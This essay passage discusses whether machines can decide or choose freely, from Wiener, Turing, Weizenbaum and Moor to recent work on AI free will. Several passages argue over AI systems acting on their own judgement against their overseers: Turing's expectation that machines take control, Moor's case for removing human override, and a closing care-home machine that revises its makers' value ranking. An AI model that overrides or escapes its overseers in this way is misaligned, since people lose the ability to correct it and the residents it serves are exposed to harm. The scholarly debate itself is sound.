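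Wiener thought machine translation showed how the two could work together. A learning machine needs a standard of success. A game's rules provide one, but nobody could write down rules for judging whether a translation is good. Wiener suggested a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and another translates the Danish back into English. The result must be recognisably equivalent to the original. He said passing this test was necessary but might not be enough. For example, if both machines passed the English text along unchanged, they would pass perfectly, but a Dane who can't read English still couldn't read the text.

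Wiener wanted an expert translator to act as a critic and teach the machine, as a schoolteacher does. Before the text was finished, the machine could offer several grammatical versions of each sentence, and the expert would choose the one that best fitted the sense. Eventually, the machine might learn enough that he would only have to give it an occasional refresher course. In medicine, Wiener thought machines could pick out facts to help a doctor make a diagnosis. But he thought a machine that completed the diagnosis by itself, following a fixed policy, would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

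This is a sensible division, but it depends on the human critic checking the machine's work. If a doctor has three minutes to approve each of a hundred suggested diagnoses and the machine has been right for months, he may stop reading them. He will still sign the form, so someone can be blamed, but the machine will be making the diagnoses. Sometimes no expert can act as critic. Wiener pointed out that there are no experts in atomic warfare, so nobody could teach a war machine as a translator can teach a translating machine.

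### Turing on right and wrong

Turing wrote much less about these matters. In his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he asked for "fair play" for machines, by which he meant letting them make occasional mistakes, not giving them rights. Logicians had shown that a machine which never gives a wrong answer must leave some questions unanswered, which might suggest that it can't be intelligent. Turing replied that human mathematicians blunder when they try out new methods and we give them another chance, so we should treat machines the same way.

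Tolerating a machine's mistakes is reasonable in mathematics, where a wrong proof does little harm, but in Wiener's examples nobody gets a chance to correct the mistake. Turing wanted to know whether a machine that makes mistakes can be intelligent, while Wiener wanted to know who should be held responsible for them.

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said a machine could never do, including "tell right from wrong", be kind, fall in love and enjoy strawberries and cream. He answered some of these claims separately, but not the one about right and wrong. His general answer was that people had seen thousands of machines, all built for narrow purposes and useless for anything else, and had concluded that every machine must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He attributed many of the limitations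 to the very small storage capacity of most machines.

This answer leaves open whether a machine could tell right from wrong. It shows only that we can't rule out the possibility on the grounds that no typewriter can. We can imagine teaching Turing's child machine to call returning extra change right and keeping it wrong. Turing expected critics to remain unimpressed by any such method, because once they know that it is mechanical they think it "really rather base". But they may have a better reason. A clever thief can also classify actions correctly, so we would want to know whether the machine's answers affect what it does.

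Turing also distinguished two kinds of mistake, which helps in analyzing Wiener's examples. A machine makes an error of functioning when a fault causes it to behave differently from its design. It makes an error of conclusion when, for example, it prints a false statement, which is possible only if its output means something. The bottle factory makes no error of functioning. Whether it makes an error of conclusion depends on which question it was answering. Its answer was right if the question was "How can we make the most bottles?" but terrible if it was "What should the owner do?" The owner had asked only the first question, so the mistake was his. A machine that printed "Keep the extra change" when asked what the shopper should do would have made a moral mistake of its own, at least in the sense that its answer was wrong, but it would not follow that we could blame it.

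In 1950 Turing called the fear of thinking machines the "heads in the sand" objection. He thought people who wanted to believe in human superiority needed consolation more than refutation. He took the danger more seriously the next year in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He was milder in the broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, where he said that even if we could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years.

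Wiener's 1960 article exposes a weakness in Turing's suggestion that people could control machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. Someone has to know which moments are strategic. The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example could have switched it off, but he did not know in time that he should.

Turing gave no account of machine responsibility in any of these texts. He came closest in his plan for punishing the child machine, but he defined punishment only by its effect on what the machine does later. His definition leaves out desert, though a parent who punishes a child for hitting his sister usually also thinks the child deserves it. If an educated machine did serious harm, a teacher could punish it in Turing's sense and improve its behaviour, but Turing did not say whether the machine, the teacher or the programmer should answer for the harm.

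## Whether deciding is the same as choosing

Wiener's usual objection to leaving a decision to a machine was that the machine might get it wrong. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that there are decisions people should not leave to a machine even if it gets them right. He had written ELIZA, an early program that carried on a typed conversation, and had watched people credit it with human qualities.

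### Weizenbaum's two claims

People often sum up *Computer Power and Human Reason* as a contrast between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's short notice of the same title, deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, while choice comes from judgement and makes us human. This fits the book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, but the wording is the commentator's, and the notice gives no quotation marks or page number for it.

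The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum says that computers "can make judicial decisions" and "can make psychiatric judgments", and may sometimes even reach correct ones. Weizenbaum thus applied the word "judgment" to machines as well as "decision". He took back much of this by adding that computers can "flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than the most patient person, since a coin toss selects an outcome without any consideration of the case. He concluded that computers "ought not be given such tasks".

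Weizenbaum (1976), replying to a hostile review in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeats from his book that he saw "no way to put a bound" on how intelligent a computer could in principle become. But he argued that a computer gets its knowledge from its own dealings with the world, which must differ from a human being's, so its intelligence will always be "alien" to ours in a certain range of human affairs. A judge who sentences a thief, for example, has probably been tempted, ashamed and forgiven, while a machine can at best have read about these experiences.

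Weizenbaum claims that a machine lacks the judgement choosing requires, and also that people ought not to give it certain decisions. The argument about upbringing does not quite prove that machines can't choose. A man who grew up in a strict sect may be a poor judge of other people's divorces, but he still chooses when he rules on one. Weizenbaum could answer that this man had parents, has a body and knows he will die, so he is much closer to the couple than any computer is. That is true, but it shows only that a machine would choose strangely, or badly, in matters that depend on such experience.

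Even if machines can choose, there may be decisions that people ought not to hand over to them. Weizenbaum's main example in his reply is psychotherapy. He feared that treatment by a computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of what it means to be human would do our culture too much harm. He pointed out that cutting into the brain also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient and, he added, the surgeon. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes a related passage from the book, where he says that computers had amplified older pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of man. If a patient comes to think of himself as a faulty mechanism, this harms him whether or not the machine treating him can choose.

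However, his reason is stronger if machines can't choose. A computer that understood a patient as well as a good therapist does would not be treating him as an object, and it would be harder to say what the patient had lost. Another of his reasons doesn't depend on what machines can do. Stephen Downes quotes Weizenbaum as rejecting projects that have "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", such as automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for snooping. But this test rules out too much, since printing also had irreversible effects that nobody foresaw, and few of us would have wanted to stop it.

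Wiener also worried that machines might not share our standards, but he took this as a reason to be careful. Weizenbaum would have objected to machines doing the work of judges and psychiatrists however careful people were, because he thought that even a correct decision would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

### McCarthy's challenge

John McCarthy of Stanford University, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote the hostile review. Weizenbaum complained that McCarthy had attributed the book to "new left" politics and had misread it as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum agreed that one of the book's main points was that computers should not do certain tasks. McCarthy had remarked that if nobody should do a task, computers shouldn't do it either. But both men thought that people should sometimes practise psychotherapy,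 and McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine doing it if the patients got better.

Some tasks are wrong to give to a machine even when they are worth doing and the machine does them well. If a man's mother is dying in hospital and he sends a robot to sit with her, he has not visited her, even if the robot is better company than he is. People also have to make their own apologies and wedding vows.

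It is less clear that psychotherapy is a task of this kind. A patient who mainly needs another person to care about him can't get that from a machine, however good its technique, though one who mainly wants to get over his fear of flying may not mind how it happens. In his reply, Weizenbaum says that treatment by computer "necessarily" leads patients to see themselves as objects, but he offers no evidence there for this prediction about patients. Someone ashamed of his drinking might find it easier to admit to a machine and think no worse of himself afterwards.

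McCarthy also challenged Weizenbaum to name a way to knowledge besides science. Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy relied on science to know that his children were his own. This was a good reply, since we know a great deal that we have never tested. But it doesn't follow that a machine could not learn such things, and Weizenbaum needed that conclusion to use such knowledge to separate choosing from calculating.

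### Moor's test of competence

Moor thought Weizenbaum was trying to settle by argument a question that people would have to answer by testing. In a narrow sense, he wrote, making a decision is just arriving at one, as when somebody picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it also includes finding out the options and weighing them. Samuel's checkers program does all of this, so Moor called it a very clear illustration of a computer deciding in the broad sense. He did not think decisions had to be conscious, because a driver in heavy traffic makes many complicated ones while thinking about something else.

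Samuel's program is a good answer to the remark about coins, but not to the argument about upbringing, because playing checkers well doesn't require having been ashamed or forgiven.

Moor's test of competence has two parts, the record of past decisions and the reasons given for them. When standards are clear, the record is usually enough. If a man keeps picking winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. When standards are fuzzy, reasons matter more. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but one can ask him to justify each of them. Moor's example of a machine that could do this was MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It could explain why it requested a piece of information and how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

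Moor used this to answer Weizenbaum's complaint that computers are outsiders. A foreign doctor may be better at treating a tribe's illnesses than any of its members, and a computer that never has an infection may know a lot about infections. He thought Weizenbaum had confused lacking information with lacking competence. This is convincing about bacteria, which behave the same way whoever studies them, but less convincing about whether a widow's grief has gone on too long, because the doctor may need to know what such a loss is like before he can tell which information matters.

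Moor then rejected three simple rules. The first was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He replied that if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, the pleasure of deciding for ourselves would not outweigh that benefit. The second was that computers should never make decisions that people make better, but Moor would accept some loss of competence to spare people boring or dangerous work. The third was that people must always be able to override the computer. Moor imagined computers that drove cars far more safely than people did, with accidents soaring whenever someone took over. He thought there would then be a persuasive argument for not letting people take over.

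Wiener and Moor may not have disagreed, since Wiener wanted a handle in an automatic car on its first trial and Moor was talking about cars with a long record. But someone who removes the handle because of a good record is relying on the roads staying much as they were when that record was set.

Moor would prohibit computers only from deciding what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them. We judge other decisions by whether they serve these goals, and by definition we have no further goals by which to judge the goals themselves. If a computer could set them, it might decide to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor also thought that people who use computers have a continuing duty to ask how competent the computers are and why a computer should be deciding at all. "One cannot sue a computer", he wrote. He assumed, without argument, that the computers he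 was discussing were not persons and so could not be morally responsible.

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) objects that people can't keep values out of a computer's decisions in this way, because values are intertwined with the decisions.

### A burglar's sentence

Court sentencing, one of Weizenbaum's own examples, illustrates Johnson's objection. In a simplified, invented case, a judge must choose between prison and probation for a burglar, and a machine estimates a 30 per cent chance that the man will burgle another house if he stays free. Prison would certainly prevent this, and its only harm would be locking up someone who would have stayed honest.

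The machine now has to compare the harm of two mistakes. If another burglary is *r* times as bad as locking up an honest man, the expected harm is 0.3*r* for probation and 0.7 for prison.

| Value of *r* | Expected cost of probation | Expected cost of prison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Probation |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Prison |

The prediction is the same in both rows. Whether the man goes to prison or home depends on how bad someone thinks it is to lock up a person who would have done no harm, which is a value judgment.

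Moor would let the machine make the prediction if its record was good, though the record would be incomplete, because nobody finds out what the men in prison would have done outside. For the sentence itself, he would look closely at the machine's reasons and insist that people set *r*. But a real sentence also depends on how much to allow for the burglar's youth, remorse and sick child, and each of these needs a number like *r*. If the machine learns from old sentences, it will pick up all these numbers without anybody deciding on them. Johnson seems to be right that Moor's prohibition can't cover every value judgment in a sentence. People can keep the machine from deciding whether to value liberty, but they will probably let it settle how much liberty counts in many particular cases.

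Wiener would ask whether the machine was given the purpose the court wants. If it were told only to minimise burglaries, it would recommend prison for every burglar, because prisoners can't burgle houses. He would also hold the judge responsible for following its advice, so the judge should have enough time and information to reject it.

Weizenbaum would object even if every prediction were accurate. I think he has a point here that he lacks in the case of an infection, because a criminal sentence is partly a reproach, and a reproach has to come from someone. The burglar may reasonably want the person who condemns him to be able to imagine having done the same. But if he has had a judge who disliked his accent, he might prefer the machine. Weizenbaum's objection is a reason to have a human judge, but how much weight it deserves compared with fairer sentences is debatable.

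### List's conditions for free will

Since 2025 some philosophers have asked directly whether AI systems can choose freely. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, gives three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action, and its beliefs and desires must control what it does.

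List explains control by what makes a difference to an action. If he votes "yes" in a committee by raising his arm, he would not have raised it without intending to vote "yes", and with that intention he would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances. His exact brain state fails this test, because if one nerve cell had fired a moment later, his arm would still have gone up. In the same way, a machine has control if its goals explain its actions better than the details of its algorithm do.

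A computer that follows fixed steps seems unable to meet the condition about alternatives. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A program might have two exact states that both count as "considering an offer", one that always leads it to accept and one that always leads it to refuse. Anyone who knows the exact state knows that only one outcome is possible, but someone who knows only that the program is considering an offer has to allow for both. List holds that free will needs alternatives at the level of the agent, and that fixed steps at a lower level do not remove them.

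The condition about alternatives excludes very little by itself. Turing's rule for steering by the digits of π would also leave both turns open to anyone who described the car only as "approaching a corner", and nobody would say the car chose. List can agree, since we can explain the car without mentioning beliefs or desires. He treats a thermostat and a simple chess computer in the same way. We can describe them as choosing, but a description without any choosing works just as well. Whether a system chooses therefore depends mostly on whether we need beliefs and desires to explain what it does.

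List thinks we might need to explain a system by its beliefs and desires when it is so complex that other explanations are practically impossible. But what is practically impossible depends on our tools. It would be odd if engineers could take away a chatbot's free will by finding a quick way to trace every step of its reasoning. List can answer that our need for such explanations is only evidence of free will, as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive. In that case, though, the engineers' present ignorance does not show that the chatbot has beliefs and desires.

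As evidence about current systems, List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that language models, which are trained to predict text, had internal units that reliably encoded places and dates. This suggests that the models have something like a map of the world, and so something like beliefs, but not that they want anything. List also mentions the objection that a model may give different people inconsistent answers, which makes it doubtful that it has settled beliefs. He concludes that many AI systems can reasonably count as agents but does not try to settle whether any of them has free will. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier suggests a stricter test for agency, that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and questions whether language models qualify.

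Many systems also do nothing until someone gives them a task. List compares them with hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The comparison covers when a system acts, but not whose aim it then pursues.

### Martela's agents

Frank Martela (2025) is bolder in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, where he thinks two artificial agents seem to meet List's three conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes them: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's drones. Martela discusses language models that engineers have combined with memory, planning and the means to act, so that the system sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics to what happens. He thinks his findings apply broadly to current agents built on language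 models.

An invented drone can show what the conditions imply, but not that any existing machine meets them, so the evidence about real systems comes mainly from Voyager. Martela argues that we have to assume such agents choose freely if we want to understand and predict them. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he says we should judge this "from the outside". Voyager is a better candidate than a chess computer because it sets many of its own goals. But if a person has told an agent to explore, and it decides to look for iron because it needs a better pickaxe, looking for iron is what Samuel called a subsidiary intention.

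Martela says these agents have "functional free will", as distinct from "physical free will". List would drop the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is inferior.

Neither List nor Martela says that free will is enough for moral responsibility. List thinks responsibility also requires moral agency, including the ability to think about right and wrong, which animals arguably lack even if they have free will. Martela calls free will one of the key conditions and says that AI is now a step closer to being responsible. He says responsibility may move from developers to the AI agent, and that developers must therefore give it a moral compass from the start.

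### The case against them

Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari, two philosophers of science in Tehran, reject this in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They accept that List's conditions are necessary but think a system that meets them has only "functional autonomy", meaning it can pursue fixed ends flexibly without constant human help. To have strong free will, it would also have to revise its ultimate goals in light of values. They hold that this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because nothing can matter to a system without feelings. They think no current AI meets this condition and that people therefore remain responsible.

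Part of their criticism misreads List, who says that goals and beliefs are real and make the difference to what an agent does. They say he treats these states as convenient summaries that cause nothing. They also cite experiments in which people credited robots with free will only if they thought the robots were conscious. These experiments show how people use the phrase "free will", but people could be wrong about what freedom requires.

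Their point about ultimate goals is better. They borrow it from the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own goals. Strictly applied, this would rule out people too, since nobody chose the upbringing that gave him his first goals. It is more reasonable to require that an agent be able to revise its goals. A woman whose parents taught her that only money matters may come to care more about her friends, and we would say that this goal is hers, even though she started from theirs. It is less obvious that she had to feel guilty to change, though it is hard to see why she would have changed if nothing had mattered to her. Jonas made a similar demand in 1953, but he tied mattering to staying alive.

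The authors also fear that developers will use List's view to escape blame by saying "the system decided, not us". That would be a bad excuse even if the system were free, just as it would be for the Roman who gave his resentful slave a torch. The danger is real, but it is a reason to reject the excuse, not to deny that machines can have free will.

| | What free choice requires | Current AI systems | Moral responsibility |
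|---|---|---|---|
| List | Goals and beliefs, alternatives for the agent, and control by its goals and beliefs | Many count as agents; he leaves their free will open | Also requires moral thinking |
| Martela | The same three conditions | Agents built on language models meet them | One step closer, but free will is not enough |
| Gholami and Hosseini-Sarvari | Also revising ultimate goals, with consciousness and emotions | None qualify | Stays with people |

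### How this compares with Wiener and Turing

List's three conditions describe a kind of selection in which an agent picks an option because of what it believes and wants. They also cover part of origination, since the action comes from the agent's own goals. They don't require the agent to have originated those goals, a requirement his critics in Tehran want to add. Nobody in this debate thinks meeting the three conditions is enough for moral choice.

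Martela's advice to judge from the outside revives Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1950 reply to Taylor. List asks for more than they did, because his intentional agent needs almost the same beliefs and desires that Taylor demanded. Taylor used this requirement to argue against Wiener's machines, but List thinks some machines meet his version of it because they have states that play the role of beliefs and desires.

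List also gives the compatibilist answer that Turing left out of his 1951 broadcast. In a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. Turing thought surprise was a sign of originality, but List gives it no weight because he thinks a free agent can be quite predictable. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, List also disagrees with him about observers, because List thinks an agent's freedom is a fact about the agent and does not depend on how observers respond to it.

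Martela goes furthest beyond Wiener when he says that responsibility may move from the developer to the machine. Under Wiener's view, a machine could share the blame, but the developer would be no less to blame.

The demand that a free machine revise its ultimate goals also conflicts with Moor's rule. A machine in a care home, told by its makers to put the residents' safety first, might come to think after some years that their independence matters more, and let a frail man walk to the shops alone. The critics say strong free will requires this sort of change, but Moor would forbid it because the machine has changed the ranking of basic values that people gave it. Its makers could have it ask for their approval before it acts on the new ranking. It could then still change its mind about what matters, but people would decide whether the man goes to the shops.
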